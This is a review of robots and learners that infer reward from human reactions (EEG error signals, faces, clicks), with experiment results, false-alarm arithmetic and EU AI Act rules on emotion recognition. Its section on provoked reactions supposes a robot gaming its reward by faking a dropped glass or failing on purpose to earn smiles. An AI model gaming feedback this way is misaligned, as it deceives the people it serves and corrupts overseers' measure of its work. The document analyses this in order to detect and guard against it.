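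Some tasks have no informative moves. For example, in a straight corridor with a possible goal at each end, every step towards one goal is a step away from the other. Grizou and colleagues suggest adding a "stop" action that is correct only at the goal. Stopping in the middle is wrong for either goal, so the reaction to it is an example of disapproval.

Another remedy is to use prior knowledge of the signal. EEG has more power on average after an error than after a correct action. Iturrate and colleagues therefore multiply each goal's score by the average power of the reactions labeled "wrong" under that goal, divided by the average power of those labeled "correct". When two interpretations assign opposite labels to the reactions, this favors the one in which the "wrong" reactions have more power.

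### Results with error-related potentials

*Robot learning simultaneously a task and how to interpret human instructions* (Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2013) introduced the method, using speech rather than brain signals. On his website, Grizou describes the first demonstration as a pick-and-place robot that had to identify the arrangement of cubes its user had in mind.

Live tests with ErrPs followed in 2014 and 2015. In both, people watched a cursor on a 5-by-5 grid and judged whether each action was correct. The cursor could move in four directions or signal that it had reached the goal.

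| | *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* | Iturrate and colleagues (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 8 |
| Session | 5 runs of 200 actions | 500 actions, with a new goal after each one reached |
| Actions until the first goal | 85 on average (47 to 157) to identify the goal in a run | 165 on average (79 to 265) to reach the first goal |
| Wrong goals | 0 of 20 | 12 of 67 |

At one action every three seconds, 85 actions take a little over four minutes. In the 2015 experiment, 165 actions took about 16 minutes including rests. That average covers the first goal the cursor reached, whether or not it was the intended one. Later goals took about 60 actions each, because the decoder could reuse what it had learned about the person's signals.

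Iturrate and colleagues also used the same EEG to simulate a decoder with ordinary calibration. It needed an average of 202 labeled examples and then about 103 more actions to reach its first goal. Self-calibration saved the 202 actions of calibration but added about 60 actions to the search. Over 500 actions, the self-calibrating decoder reached an average of 6.9 correct goals, compared with 4.0 for the simulated one. But 18% of the goals it reached were wrong, compared with about 2.5% for the simulated decoder. A wrong goal does little harm on a grid, but for someone steering a wheelchair, avoiding one would be well worth 200 actions of calibration.

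Grizou and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier test with recorded EEG. Self-calibration made no mistakes on the first goal, while decoders calibrated with 200 to 400 examples found the right first goal in only 23% to 76% of runs, depending on the amount of calibration and the quality of the EEG. Live use may be harder because the cursor sometimes moves to gather information instead of approaching the goal. Iturrate and colleagues suspect that this confuses people, an effect that recorded EEG can't capture. They also suggest that the decoder is unstable at first, and that reaching more goals gives it more chances to be wrong.

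Self-calibration can also provide the labels that other decoders need. In the 2015 experiment, it labeled more than 90% of the reactions correctly for every participant, despite the wrong goals, probably because neighboring squares imply mostly the same correct moves. A goal that is off by one square therefore leads to only a few wrong labels. For five of the eight participants, a decoder trained on these labels was about as accurate as one trained on the true labels. For the other three, it was about 8 percentage points less accurate.

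The method requires people to keep the same goal in mind until the cursor reaches a goal. If someone changes their mind halfway, neither goal explains all their reactions. The method also can't find a goal that is missing from the list.

### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) does not use a list of goals. In each round, the learner observes a context $x$, takes an action $a$ and receives feedback $y$, such as an EEG recording. The learner never observes the reward $r$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It has to find both a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$, which converts feedback into a number between 0 and 1. Like EMPATHIC's decoder, $\psi$ does not receive the state of the task.

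Xie and colleagues maximize the improvement in decoded reward over a policy known to be bad, usually random behavior. Maximizing the decoded reward itself doesn't work, because a decoder that always outputs 1 gives every policy a perfect score.

They also assume that the feedback depends only on the reward, so for the same reward it must not vary with the context or the action. For example, a person who smiles at success must smile the same way whether the robot fetched a cup or closed a door.

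Let $V(\pi)$ be the share of rounds in which the policy succeeds. Under this assumption, its average decoded reward is

$$V(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi)\,E[\psi \mid r=1] + (1-V(\pi))\,E[\psi \mid r=0]$$

Subtracting the same expression for the bad policy gives

$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi, \qquad \Delta\psi = E[\psi \mid r=1] - E[\psi \mid r=0]$$

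The first factor is how much better the policy really is than the bad one, and the second is how well the decoder separates success from failure. For any decoder with a positive $\Delta\psi$, a better policy therefore scores higher, even though the learner never observes a reward.

### Why the reversed decoder also fits

The product is also positive when both factors are negative. If the decoder interprets failure as success and the policy learns to fail, the combination looks like an improvement over random behavior. This is the same ambiguity as in the T-shaped corridor.

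Suppose a robot can choose one of three objects, only one of which is good. A decoder outputs 1 after 80% of good choices and 40% of bad ones, a difference of $\Delta\psi = 0.4$. Random choice succeeds a third of the time, so always choosing the good object gives an improvement of $(1 - 1/3) \times 0.4 = 0.27$. If the decoder is reversed and the robot always chooses a bad object, the improvement is $(0 - 1/3) \times (-0.4) = 0.13$. The improvement is twice as large with the correct decoder because random choice fails more often than it succeeds, which leaves more room to improve than to get worse.

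With only two objects, one good and one bad, both scores would be 0.2 and the learner could not choose between the interpretations. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that the bad policy is bad enough. Their formal condition is stricter than this example needs, because it allows for a reversed decoder that separates the feedback perfectly. With three objects, the condition requires $\Delta\psi$ to be above 0.5, so their guarantee would not cover this decoder, although the correct interpretation still scores higher.

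Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The learner had to name the digit, and its feedback was an image of a 1 if it was right and an image of a 0 if it was wrong. It had no information about which image meant success. After 60,000 random guesses, it named 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner that received the true reward for each guess and 91% for ordinary supervised learning.

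This shows that the idea works, but under conditions much easier than interpreting human reactions. Images of 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart, and a computer can generate as many as the learner needs. At three seconds per reaction, 60,000 reactions would take 50 hours. Even the version that learned as it went started with 4,000 random guesses, which would take more than three hours at that rate.

Grouping similar feedback without considering the actions is not always enough. Xie and colleagues describe ten tasks, each with a different digit that signals success while the other nine signal failure. If the learner guesses at random, all ten digits appear equally often in every task, so the digit images alone don't reveal which one means success. The learner has to notice which feedback it can make more common by changing its actions.

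This also makes the method vulnerable when feedback depends directly on the action. Suppose an observer's eyes follow a cursor and the electrodes pick up the eye movements. A decoder that outputs 1 whenever the eyes move left, combined with a policy of always moving left, achieves the largest possible improvement over random behavior without any information about what the person wants. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that EEG can violate their assumption because each moment of the signal resembles the one before. They suggest removing such influences statistically before learning starts.

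### People who express themselves differently

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the assumption by letting feedback depend on the action as well as the reward. It still assumes that everyone reacts to the same action and reward in the same way.

In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) make the opposite choice for recommender systems. They let feedback differ between users but assume that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content. Their method measures how well a user's feedback reveals which item the system showed. Suppose it shows each of ten articles 10% of the time. If a user clicks on everything, a click leaves the probability of each article at 10%. If the user reacts with "haha" to only one article, a "haha" raises that article's probability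 to nearly 100%. The method treats feedback as meaningful when it more than doubles the probability of the item shown.

The threshold of two comes from assuming that users are indifferent more than half the time when the system shows items at random. An indifferent reaction can then at most double the probability of an item.

But meaningful feedback could be good or bad. Using their own production data, Maghakian and colleagues found that a version with only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, sometimes maximized obviously negative feedback. They therefore added a third state, dissatisfied, and some feedback known to be negative, which sometimes follows dissatisfaction but never satisfaction. For a robot, this feedback could be a user pressing an emergency stop.

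In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half of the users gave the words the opposite meanings. The method separated both the users and the words cleanly into two groups without any information about which convention each user followed. Maghakian and colleagues also used data on Facebook reactions and logs from a real recommender.

They assume that feedback reveals the reward perfectly once the user is known. This is a serious obstacle for faces, because the assumption is false if the same person smiles at both successes and failures.

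Later research has mainly added mathematical guarantees. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for this setting with provably *sublinear regret*. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best available policy, and sublinear means that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithms achieve this partly because their reward estimate errs on the low side, which makes the learner less likely to pursue rewards that don't exist. The experiments used images and text as feedback.

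All of these methods treat each round as a separate decision, but a robot's actions usually affect what it can do next. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to tasks with several steps. According to the paper, it is the first to do so for feedback that differs between people.

### Comparison with two-stage training

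| | Two-stage training | Self-calibration | Interaction-grounded learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data before use | Reactions to a task with known reward | None | None |
| Data during use | Enough reactions to infer the new reward | 85 to 165 reactions for the first goal, with ErrPs | 60,000 rounds in the digit test |
| What the designer has to know | The training task's reward | All possible goals and the correct actions for each | That random behavior usually fails |
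| What distinguishes good from bad | Reward labels | Actions that rule out the mirror image, or knowledge of the signal | The rarity of success, or feedback known to be negative |
| Likely failure | Reactions mean something else in the new task | The real goal is missing or has a mirror image | Reactions depend on the action itself |

The two newer methods have a big advantage because they learn from the deployment task itself. Self-calibration can therefore still work if a reaction's meaning changes between tasks, a change that would cause errors in an EMPATHIC decoder. But a self-calibrating robot has to act before it has inferred what the person wants, and some of its actions serve only to gather information.

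Combining the methods makes more sense than choosing one. Iturrate and colleagues suggest a few minutes of ordinary calibration before self-calibration takes over. A decoder trained on other people could serve the same purpose, because even a poor one can resolve the mirror-image ambiguity. If it classifies 60% of reactions correctly and its errors are independent, it will pick the correct one of the two opposite interpretations about 83% of the time after 21 reactions. Self-calibration could then provide labels for fine-tuning it. This would fail for a person whose reactions are the reverse of most people's, because the decoder would pick the wrong interpretation.

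None of these experiments used spontaneous facial reactions. The self-calibration experiments used speech and ErrPs, and the interaction-grounded learning experiments used images, text, simulated words, and website users' clicks and emoji. Faces may be harder for both methods. In simulations with artificial signals, self-calibration reached no decision within 500 actions when a fully calibrated classifier would have been right less than 60% of the time.

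The Robotaxi videos would allow a first test of self-calibration on faces. A researcher could hide the rewards, suppose that each of the three objects in turn is the good one, and check which set of labels best separates the observer's reactions. Guessing would identify the passenger a third of the time. Swapping the good and bad labels would not produce another valid hypothesis, because exactly one of the three objects is good. Observers reacted to roadblocks and parked cars in much the same way, which helps because the correct labels put both in the "bad" class, but it also means the test could not identify which of the two is worse.

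## Running a decoder among people

In live use, people talk to each other, check their phones and smile for reasons unrelated to the robot. A decoder that ranks recorded reactions well can still fail in these conditions, because it interrupts people too often or because the robot learns to make people look pleased instead of doing its job.

### A robot that asks when a face changes

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that detects its own errors from people's reactions while it works. OpenFace measures the user's facial movements, and a classifier flags each moment that looks like a possible response to an error. If it flags more than half of a four-second window, the system checks whether the arm was moving at the time or in the three seconds before. If so, the arm pauses and asks a yes-or-no question such as "Is everything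 going according to plan?" When the user answers that nothing is wrong, the system becomes less sensitive for a while.

A language model also checks speech for reactions that might concern an error, and users can report an error directly at any time. Half of the 28 participants used a comparison version that relied only on spoken reports. Everyone built a bench from pipes that the arm handed over, then told the arm how to pack food and office supplies into two boxes. The arm made two planned errors in each task, such as fetching the wrong pipe.

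| | Bench: asks | Bench: reports only | Packing: asks | Packing: reports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Average delay | 9.0 s | 11.2 s | 4.8 s | 6.7 s |
| Errors detected from a facial or spoken reaction | 38.5% | – | 53.8% | – |
| Errors detected from the face | 23% | – | 46% | – |

The perfect scores are weak evidence about reading faces, because they include errors that people reported out loud and count only errors that participants said they had noticed. The 46% is more interesting because the classifier was trained on recordings of other people doing an assembly task, so both the people and the packing task were new to it.

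However, the paper mentions that false alarms led to unnecessary questions but doesn't report how many or at what rate. A robot that asked a question after every movement would also have detected every error, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the faces and how much from frequent questions.

The gain in speed is also uncertain. For reactions, the measured time ended when the system suspected an error, before the user had confirmed it. In the bench task, the system suspected errors an average of 7.7 seconds after they occurred, compared with 9.8 seconds for spoken reports to the same robot. In the packing task, it suspected them later than users reported them, at 5.4 seconds against 4.0, though the difference was not significant.

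People also reported errors sooner to the robot that asked questions than to the one that didn't. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the questions encouraged people to speak up. But the questions would have produced this difference even if nobody changed their behavior. Suppose five people would report an error after 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds, an average of 8. If the robot asks at 9 seconds, only the three fastest people still report the error, and the average drops to 6.

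Participants preferred the robot that asked. Their median satisfaction with its handling of errors was 6.25 out of 7, against 5 for the other robot, and they rated it a better teammate (5.22 against 4.44). Some saw even the unnecessary questions as a sign that the robot was paying attention. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake and was relieved when it noticed by itself. These ratings come from a single short session, and people may have less patience with a robot that asks the same thing every day.

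### A coffee robot in a hallway

In *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm made coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present. Cameras recorded people's reactions, but the robot didn't respond to them. The researchers analyzed 39 visits by 49 people, and 13 of those visits were by groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors, some planned and some not.

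The researchers who annotated the videos found that people reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. They could see the errors and look for a reaction to each one, but a decoder has to find the reactions among everything else people do.

| Reaction | After an error (% of 43 errors) | At other times (% of 39 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
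| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The columns count different things, since a visit lasted more than five minutes and offered many chances to smile. Still, nobody grimaced at any other time, so a grimace was strong evidence of an error, but a detector that relied on grimaces alone would have missed four errors in five. Smiles were common and ambiguous, as in Robotaxi. Helping the robot by hand was fairly common and specific to errors, but a decoder whose only input is the face would miss it.

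Reactions were also slow, beginning an average of 18.8 seconds after the error could first be seen, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. A few very late reactions probably account for much of that average, but EMPATHIC's reaction window, which covers at most 3.6 seconds after an event, would miss them. People looked at their phones in 38% of visits and filmed the robot in 44%, and the phones often hid their faces.

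Groups said something informative about 22 of the 23 robot errors they experienced, such as what had caused the error, while people on their own did so for 3 of 20. But groups also produced about four irrelevant sentences per minute, compared with one every ten minutes from people on their own. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several members share. This helps less than it seems to, because people in a group react to each other. If one person laughs at the robot and two friends laugh because she did, the three laughs are little more evidence than one.

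Some visitors reacted to things that weren't errors. The robot deliberately took two cups at once to protect people from the heat, but some visitors thought it had made a mistake. A decoder that flags this moment correctly detects that the visitor saw a mistake, but the designer would count it as a false alarm.

### How reactions change with exposure

Reactions tended to become clearer as a mistake continued. In one visit, the robot dropped a coffee capsule, went through the motions of loading it, and brewed hot water. A visitor first said "Oh no" and soon explained what would go wrong next. Of the 22 errors that the robot didn't fix immediately, 14 led to further reactions, and in 9 of those the later reactions were more explicit. A decoder that assigned each reaction to the robot's latest movement would attribute reactions to the dropped capsule to the brewing instead.

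In the 13 visits with more than one error, people stepped in to help in 9 and lost interest in 6, for example by walking away. Of the seven people who came back, five stopped filming the robot and three paid less attention to it.

Three of the seven also reacted when the robot succeeded at something it had previously got wrong. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. Correctly loading a capsule is worth the same on every visit, so these reactions fit prediction error better than reward. Three people is a small sample, but they were ordinary customers whom nobody had asked to judge the robot.

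Reactions faded in a laboratory study too. Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025), in *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, had 42 people instruct a "trainee robot", played by an actor in mirrored sunglasses. In two of the three conditions, the actor made deliberate errors with six of the twelve items. People usually reacted less to the last error than to the first. One participant laughed, bent forward and smiled at the first error, but only smiled and said "ok" at the fourth. Some people showed no immediate reaction to errors and simply repeated the instruction more clearly. People may respond differently to a machine than to an actor, but a decoder that relies on how people react to early errors would probably miss more errors as the novelty wears off.

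### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a decoder catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm after 10% of correct actions. If $e$ is the share of actions that are errors, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.8\,e}{0.8\,e + 0.1\,(1-e)}$$

| Errors among 1,000 actions | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
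| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

As with the frowns in the earlier example, the share of alarms that mark real errors depends on how common errors are. When errors are rare, false alarms outnumber the errors caught. A designer who tests the decoder on a balanced set of clips will see a share of 89% and may be surprised by the 30%. The share also falls as the robot improves, because there are fewer errors to catch.

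How much this matters depends on what the robot does after an alarm. If it stops or undoes its work every time, it will do so unnecessarily after 70% of alarms when one action in twenty is an error. That may still be worthwhile if a missed error is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, since there are about 2.4 false alarms for every correct one.

A robot that learns from the average of many reactions is less affected by false alarms. If each alarm subtracts one point from its reward, correct actions lose 0.1 points on average and wrong ones lose 0.8, however rare errors are. Averaging works only if false alarms are spread evenly over the correct actions. If people always look puzzled when the coffee robot correctly takes two cups, it will learn to take one.

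Waiting for repeated evidence also helps. Suppose the robot puts cups on a certain shelf three times and acts only if at least two of the three reactions trigger an alarm. If the reactions are independent, it will now catch 90% of bad choices and wrongly flag only 2.8% of good ones. If one choice in twenty is bad, 63% of the choices it flags will be bad. However, the robot may have to make the same mistake three times, which is acceptable when it misplaces a cup but not when it drops one.

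The four-second window in the bench and packing experiment doesn't provide independent evidence of this kind, because a single smile can fill most of it. The window mainly filters out momentary software errors. Checking whether the arm was moving can remove irrelevant reactions, but it can also discard reactions to a long pause. One planned packing error was a seven-second pause in mid-task. Under the rule as Stiber and colleagues describe it, the system would ignore a puzzled face five seconds into that pause, because the arm had been still for too long.

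Asking the person is often the best option if answering takes little effort. If one action in twenty is an error, the decoder in the table would prompt 135 questions per 1,000 actions and find 40 of the 50 errors, or about one error for every 3.4 questions. The answers could also be used as labels to fine-tune the decoder. But the robot would never ask about the 10 errors the decoder misses, so it should also ask occasionally at random moments.

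### Provoked and performed reactions

A decoder's output can stop tracking reward because the robot directly influences the person's facial expression. Suppose a robot that serves drinks gets a pleased face 30% of the time when it simply hands over the glass, and 60% of the time when it pretends to drop the glass and then catches it. If the robot gets one point for each pleased face, the trick earns twice as many points on average as good service. The robot would learn this through ordinary trial and error, even with no understanding of people.

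Reactions to the coffee robot make this plausible. People smiled after 60% of its errors, and some were visibly pleased when it succeeded at something it had failed at before. A robot that learned from smiles could therefore get more reward by failing occasionally. The coffee robot did not learn from people's faces, though, so this is inferred rather than observed.

Cui and colleagues describe an earlier system by Zadok and colleagues that predicts how likely people demonstrating a task are to smile, then steers a learning agent towards behavior with a higher predicted chance of a smile. The designers intended this, and it improved the agent's exploration. The system comes close to a case of a robot learning to amuse people at the expense of its task, but it shows only that a program can pursue predicted smiles.

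A system's incentive to provoke reactions depends on how it uses them. EMPATHIC's taxi has less reason to provoke smiles because it treats them as evidence about an object, not as a reward, though misleading smiles can still give it a false belief about the object. An agent that adds decoded reactions to its reward can increase that reward by provoking favorable ones, so it needs an occasional check that doesn't use the decoder, such as counting how many drinks arrived unspilled.

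People can also change their expressions on purpose. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that tries to move along busy walkways without disturbing anyone. If a visitor learned that scowling made it turn back, they could scowl to clear their own path, and the robot would get in other people's way.

Most performances will be friendlier than that. Some people will exaggerate to help the robot, as the museum visitors did, and a decoder trained on spontaneous faces could misestimate how strong their reactions are. Others may hide their annoyance out of politeness. In the laundry study, people often apologized for the actor's deliberate errors, and a decoder might classify an apologetic smile as approval.

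Researchers can hide a decoder's purpose during data collection, but hiding it in a product would be deceptive and often illegal. A designer should therefore collect some training data from people who know exactly what the system does with their faces.

### Consent

The misuse that Cui and colleagues describe in most detail is applying the same method to record reactions to advertisements, political messages or online content without consent. Someone could then use the recordings to infer people's views on sensitive topics or to make the messages more persuasive. Consent matters more here than for a system with buttons, because the decoder needs no deliberate action from the observer and so can work without their cooperation.

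The coffee robot's privacy measures are a reasonable model for a public place. Tape on the floor marked the area where the cameras recorded, signs explained the recording, and customers gave consent on a touch screen before ordering. A separate camera detected when someone approached, but the system didn't store its video. The researchers also left out the speech of passersby. But people have to read a sign to know what the tape means, and the arrangement would be hard to copy with a robot that moves around a home.

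### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines an *emotion recognition system* as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The law firm Freshfields lists facial expressions and body movements among such data. The Act's requirements depend mainly on where the system is used.

| Use | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
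| Emotion recognition elsewhere | People exposed to it must be told | 2 August 2026 |
| Emotion recognition elsewhere | Duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

The last date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It did not postpone the duty to tell people. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that emotion recognition gets no grace period and that the duty also covers systems that analyze recordings later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

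The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines interpret the ban broadly, counting hiring as part of work and admissions as part of education. A commercial robot that read faces in a warehouse, or students' faces in a university hallway, could therefore be illegal in the EU. Reading customers' faces is allowed, but a café robot that watches customers will usually see the staff as well, and under the guidelines no employees should be tracked.

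The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. A factory robot might qualify if it stopped whenever a nearby worker looked alarmed. But it could not use the same recordings to learn which parts the worker prefers to receive first, because the guidelines rule out using such data for any other purpose.

Outside work and education, organizations that use such a system must tell people it is operating. They can do this with a written notice, an icon or a spoken announcement, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026). The European Commission adds that this duty does not include explaining the system's purpose. A notice could therefore comply with this rule without mentioning that the robot learns from people's faces, although data protection law has its own requirements. People who use a system privately are exempt, so a family with a household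 robot would apparently not have to warn its guests.

### Is decoded reward an emotion?

A reaction decoder might output "probably −5" without naming an emotion, and the Act's definition doesn't mention reward. The Act excludes the detection of obvious expressions and gestures, such as a smile or a frown, unless a system uses them to infer emotions. A designer could argue that the decoder infers a fact about the taxi directly from a frown, without inferring an emotion.

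That argument looks weak for faces. The decoder works only because the frown shows that the observer is displeased, and the Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, amusement and surprise. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines also treat attitudes as equivalent to emotions, so that nobody can avoid the ban by changing the terminology. The argument looks especially weak for EMPATHIC's network, which is trained partly to predict whether a reaction is positive, negative or neutral. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the example of a system that infers a player's emotional state from a recording of their face during a computer game, which is similar to filming someone who watches Robotaxi.

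The designer might instead say that the decoder infers what people want, not what they feel. This would not avoid the duty to tell people, because the definition of emotion recognition includes intentions. It might not avoid the ban either. The ban mentions only emotions, so the Future of Privacy Forum thinks inferring intentions is probably allowed, but Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to intentions. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could decide otherwise.

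Decoders of error-related potentials are harder to classify. A decoder that reports only that someone noticed an error seems to detect a thought rather than a feeling, but the Act lists surprise as an emotion. Until a regulator or court settles the question, it would be safest to treat any decoder of approval or disapproval as emotion recognition and keep it out of workplaces and schools in the EU.

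Research is less restricted, but under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarized by Mondaq, the transparency duties would apply once people use a research system or its outputs for purposes other than research.

### Tests before use

A designer who wants to put a reaction decoder into service should be able to show results from these tests:

1. **New people.** Test the decoder on people who contributed nothing to its training, including people from every group that will use it. Report each person's result as well as the average.

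2. **New tasks.** Choose a task whose reward you know, hide the reward from the agent, and see whether the decoder recovers it. Check the threshold as well as the ranking. Use new people here too.

3. **Shuffled reactions.** Train the same agent again with reactions taken from other episodes. If it learns almost as well, the reactions aren't what is teaching it. With 19 shuffled runs, the real run has only a 1 in 20 chance of coming first by luck.

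4. **False alarms at the real error rate.** Record long periods in which the robot does everything right. Even if the decoder raises no false alarm in 300 correct actions, its true rate could be as high as 1%.

5. **A live trial.** Let people get on with their own work, alone and in groups, over several days, and tell them what the system does. Measure how well the robot does its task without using the decoder, and compare the first day with the last. If the decoded scores rise while the task results stay the same, the robot may be learning to provoke reactions, or people may be performing for it.
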